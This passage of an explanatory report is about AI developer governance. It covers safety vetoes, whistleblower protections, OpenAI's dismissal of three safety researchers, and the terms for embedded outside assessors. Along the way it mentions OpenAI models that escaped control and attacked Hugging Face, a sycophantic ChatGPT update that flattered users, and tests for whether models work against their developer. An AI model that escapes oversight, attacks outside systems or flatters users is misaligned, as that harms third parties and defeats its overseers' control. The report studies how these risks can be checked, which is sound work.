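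The objection I would take most seriously in designing one, a director might say, is that product teams become careless when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Suppose Heron's product team catches 60% of serious faults on its own, so 40% reach customers. The company then adds a reviewer with a veto:

| Faults the team catches | Faults reaching customers with a good reviewer (catches 70% of the rest) | With a weak reviewer (catches 30% of the rest) |
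|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 28% |
| 40% | 18% | 42% |
| 20% | 24% | 56% |

Customers are better off with the good reviewer than they were before, even if the team stops checking altogether, because only 30% of faults would get through. The weak reviewer leaves them worse off if the team itself catches fewer than about 43% of faults. A veto holder without enough staff, time or access can therefore be worse for customers than no veto holder.

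Finally, a single cautious person could block useful products for bad reasons. This is the main argument for a written override, which lets the company correct a mistaken veto and requires the chief executive to sign the correction. A skeptical regulator might answer that the override should not extend to catastrophic risks, because the chief executive would be accepting a danger on behalf of people who never agreed to it. For a model above the highest danger threshold, it makes more sense to let only an independent board committee override the veto.

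### A checklist for a veto that can work

The White House accord leaves it largely to each company whether its new internal team can stop anything. A board that wants the team to have real power could require the following:

- One named person holds the veto, with a named deputy. If both refuse to sign, nobody else can sign for them.
- A launch waits for the holder's signature, and the servers won't run the model for customers without it.
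- The veto covers updates, small trials, launches by partners and use inside the company. The holder decides whether a doubtful case counts.
- An independent board committee appoints the holder, sets her pay and is the only body that can dismiss her or move her to another job. It gives its reasons in writing.
- She gets cash instead of shares, and no part of her pay depends on launch dates or revenue.
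- She has her own budget and testers, and sees the full results as well as the summary.
- She can delay any launch by 14 days without proving a fault, and can renew the delay once.
- The chief executive can override her only in writing and before the launch, with a copy to the board committee that day. Above the most dangerous threshold, only the committee can override her.
- The head of product also signs for the safety of the model, and remains responsible for faults his team should have found.
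- The company publishes the yearly number of delays, vetoes and overrides, even if it keeps the details secret.
- Once a year, the committee has outsiders such as embedded assessors plant a serious fault in a model close to launch, without telling the holder, and checks whether the launch stops.

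## Protecting staff who report problems and letting outsiders inspect

A head of safety can't veto a launch over a fault she doesn't know about. She depends on the staff who run the tests to tell her, and they may have good reason to keep quiet. A company can make it safer for them to speak up. It can also let outsiders look for problems, though outsiders need staff to tell them where to look.

### The cost of objecting

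Suppose Heron's evaluation lead has $1.2 million in unvested equity and thinks she has a 5% chance of being dismissed if she openly complains about the three attempts per task. Her expected loss of equity is $60,000, on top of the $58,000 she could expect to lose through a missed promotion, and she gains nothing personally if the complaint succeeds.

An anonymous channel lowers this cost if several people could have written the complaint. If five people knew about the three attempts and her manager can only guess, he picks her one time in five, and her expected loss falls from $118,000 to about $24,000. But if she raised the problem at last week's meeting, he doesn't need to guess. Someone who has already objected openly needs protection from dismissal instead. That protection works best if the employer has to prove it had another reason for firing her, because an employee can rarely prove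 what her manager was thinking.

The complaint also has to reach someone who can act on it and who would lose little if the launch were delayed. Heron's chief executive agreed to the launch date, so a committee of independent directors would be a better recipient than anyone who works for him. The directors have to answer quickly, since a complaint made on the first of Heron's 11 test days is nearly useless if the answer takes a month. If they do nothing, staff need to be able to go to a regulator.

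### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The letter argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal.

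According to The Verge, the letter made four demands of companies. They should not forbid former staff to criticize them. They should provide a "verifiably" anonymous way to report concerns, which the letter wanted to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should let staff raise concerns in public. And they should not retaliate against whistleblowers, including people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

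Platformer thought the letter lacked detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its organizers, made only one specific complaint to the New York Times, about the Bing test in India, which Microsoft still denied at the time. The signatories may have had more to tell, since agreements stopped some of them from speaking freely.

### What protects staff now

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. OpenAI says that its policy forbids retaliation and that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle hotline reports, so people who work for an executive may handle a complaint about that executive's launch date.

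OpenAI's policy lists several kinds of misconduct, including breaches of law and "intentional violations of OpenAI policies" on AI safety. Using three attempts per task would be neither. OpenAI also welcomes reports of problems the policy doesn't list, but an employee who needs protection would prefer to report one that it does.

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says on an undated page that OpenAI's whistleblowing policy is the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer. When the page was written, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

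California's Senate Bill 53 goes further than these policies in some ways. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

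The law covers some dangers that are otherwise legal, but only "specific and substantial" ones that could lead to a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The staff who thought the flattering version of ChatGPT felt off would have had trouble meeting that standard, because the update harmed people one at a time.

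Heron's evaluation lead would have a different difficulty, because she knows only that the test was too weak to show whether the model is dangerous. She would have a much better case if the framework had promised ten attempts per task, because breaking a published framework violates the law. A vague commitment therefore also gives less protection to an employee who reports that the company isn't keeping it.

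| Route | Whom it protects | Dangers that break no law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Staff | Reports welcome, but not on the list of misconduct | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage severe risks | Only potential catastrophes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody specifically | Left to the state's general whistleblower law | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
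| EU reporting channel | People who report breaches of the AI Act | Mostly not covered | Open since November 2025, with legal protection from August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers | Still a bill |

New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before passing it. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees, former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the conduct is illegal. But most staff at the leading American developers work in California.

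The European Union's AI Office takes anonymous reports through an encrypted website. Under EU rules, authorities normally have three months to tell a whistleblower what action they have taken, and Heron would have launched by then. EU whistleblower protections would also be of little use to someone whose American employer dismisses her in San Francisco.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, comes closest to the protections requested in the letter. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a serious danger, even if that failure is legal, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

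None of these routes clearly protects an employee who takes confidential evidence to the press after every other channel has failed. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell, and OpenAI soon had a dispute about this.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

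OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details.

The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and their individual accounts differ a good deal. Korbak had been a contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had invited to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep the reasoning of AI models readable, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.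 Koch said OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's account does not involve outsiders. She said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

Both sides could be telling the truth about Korbak. His job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have told it something OpenAI's rules didn't allow him to share. To settle this, an assessor would need the written rules for contact with METR, the messages, and the penalties OpenAI has given to staff who mishandled equally sensitive material for commercial reasons. If a salesperson who sent a customer a confidential roadmap got only a warning, the researchers' explanation would look more plausible.

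OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute in April 2024, when it reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for leaking. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, found the stated grounds flimsy and had seen no denial of the account of the dismissal, but that account came mostly from Aschenbrenner himself.

Reporting normally means telling someone the law or the company has authorized to listen, and leaking means telling anyone else. Telling an invited evaluator something could be either, because the company has authorized the evaluator to hear only some things. Korbak had to judge which things those were during ordinary conversation, with his job at stake. A company could make such conversations much safer for staff by listing the few kinds of information they must not share, permitting everything else, and letting a board committee decide whether someone broke the rule.

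The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely. Even a small perceived risk could be enough to do that. If the evaluation lead now thinks answering an outsider's question carries a 1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $12,000, and she can avoid it by saying she's busy.

### Six days to investigate the July attack

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the inquiry had only three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had just six days to go through well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million messages between the models.

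Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours between them, so to read a million messages, each would have had to read more than 90 a minute. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model to do the reading, one of the models involved in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

OpenAI also limited what they could examine. They received much fuller data only near the end, and Greenblatt wrote that it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the activity. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although an OpenAI team had noticed related behavior in late May and the company did not understand what was happening until about a week after the attack.

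Three people with six days could reasonably limit their inquiry to a short period, but the period they examined left out the months when two employees were warning executives about poor monitoring. This made it hard to find out whether launch pressure had contributed, and they could describe what the models did much better than they could explain why staff had let it continue.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could ask about that, and they wouldn't need to accept a six-day limit. Not For Private Gain argues that the safety commitments these officials obtained from OpenAI apply to how its staff tested the model, supervised it and resumed work afterwards.

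### The terms for embedded assessors

After the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer. In September, Altman called "employee-like access" a great idea. The access OpenAI announced in November was much narrower than Anthropic's.

| Assessor | Staff and time | What they examine | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
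| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can redact certain categories but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their developer, from training to internal use | Redactions on request, and remarks by staff need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Redactions on request, and nothing about internal-only models |
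| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Redactions and delays on request |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The inner workings of models in training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

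Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors at OpenAI have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

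Access to Slack can matter a great deal. The best clue that OpenAI's staff had recognized the flattering ChatGPT update as sycophantic was a Slack channel they had created to discuss it. An assessor without Slack access would have had to hear about the channel from an employee, and another rule limits the publication of what employees say. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That right is worth having because readers could learn something from repeated refusals on one subject.

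*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that testers got 11 days instead of 21, since nobody can exploit that finding and it is most useful before the launch.

### Who pays and who chooses

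Both companies chose their own assessors. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, but can screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The assessors are fairly independent financially. Transluce receives computing power, equipment and workspace for its pilot, but no other payment. METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

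But access is also a reward, so an assessor who embarrasses a company may worry about not being invited back. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, and the two have not settled the details. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

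METR's first results suggest that its ties haven't compromised its independence, since they include a finding that a captured evaluator would probably have withheld. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

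The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less reassuring about redaction. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. The assessment may have begun under older terms, so METR's next report will be a better test of the new ones.

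### Inspecting more than the models

The published terms describe access to models, training records, test results and monitoring, but don't mention bonus plans, team targets or promotion cases. Apollo will publish a report on "training incentives", but that term refers to the behavior that training rewards in models, not to how OpenAI rewards its staff.

Giving outside inspectors the same access as employees wouldn't let them check incentives, because an ordinary employee can't open a colleague's performance review. Inspectors would need access closer to that of a human resources director, or of an auditor who can ask that director for a sample of files.

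A good reason to give assessors such access is that, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes, many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Incentives are also in some ways easier to inspect than models. METR's Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so outsiders have to see the evidence instead of trusting an expert's judgment. By contrast, an assessor who has the project plans can simply count the days of testing that were lost.

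Some existing access could help. METR's role under Anthropic's September pledge includes verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, so asking to see any waivers would be an obvious step. Transluce will see the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It has also promised to publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, so it could ask for the launch schedule and report OpenAI's answer.

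### Six disclosures

These six disclosures would let outsiders check most of what matters about incentives:

| Disclosure | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| For each launch: test days in the first plan, actual test days, and how far the launch moved | The public, after the launch |
| Waivers of required tests: how many, and how often the team did the work later | The public, with the full text for assessors |
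| Bonus terms for everyone who sets or approves a launch date | The public |
| Median share of pay in equity, for evaluators and for product staff | The public |
| Each product team's main target and its paired safety limit | Assessors |
| Safety concerns from staff: how many, the median time to a reply, and how many of the named reporters left within a year | The public |

The number of staff who leave after reporting a problem is the closest thing to a public measure of retaliation. Suppose 40 people sign a safety report in a year and eight of them leave within the next 12 months, while 10% of all staff leave. If the signers were no more likely to leave than anyone else, eight or more would leave only about 4% of the time. This wouldn't prove retaliation, because unhappy people are more likely both to complain and to resign, so an assessor would need to interview the eight.

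Only assessors should see team targets, because a target can reveal what a company plans to build. Companies will object that competitors could use the other figures too, but those reveal much less. A rival learns almost nothing useful from knowing that Heron had 11 days of testing. Bonus terms might help a rival recruit staff, but Anthropic and SpaceX, as listed companies, already have to publish their top executives' pay. Anthropic's own reasons for keeping evidence private are that it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, and neither reason applies to the number of waivers.

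The security objection is more serious, because every outsider with access gives thieves another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. In a separate post, METR says it limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. The risk of theft strongly supports making assessors work on company laptops in company offices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It gives little reason to withhold a bonus plan from them, since a stolen bonus plan can't help anyone run the model.

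Disclosing median pay is a privacy problem only for small groups. If a company has three evaluators, their median pay is one person's salary, so the company should report them as part of a larger group or show the figure only to assessors.

Publishing the number of waivers could also lead managers to stop writing them and shorten the tests anyway. The assessor should therefore compare the waivers with the test logs.

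If a company still considers a document too sensitive to publish, the assessor can read it on site and publish a one-word answer to a question agreed in advance. For example, the assessor can answer "Did anyone who approved this launch stand to lose a bonus if it was late?" without revealing anything about the model.
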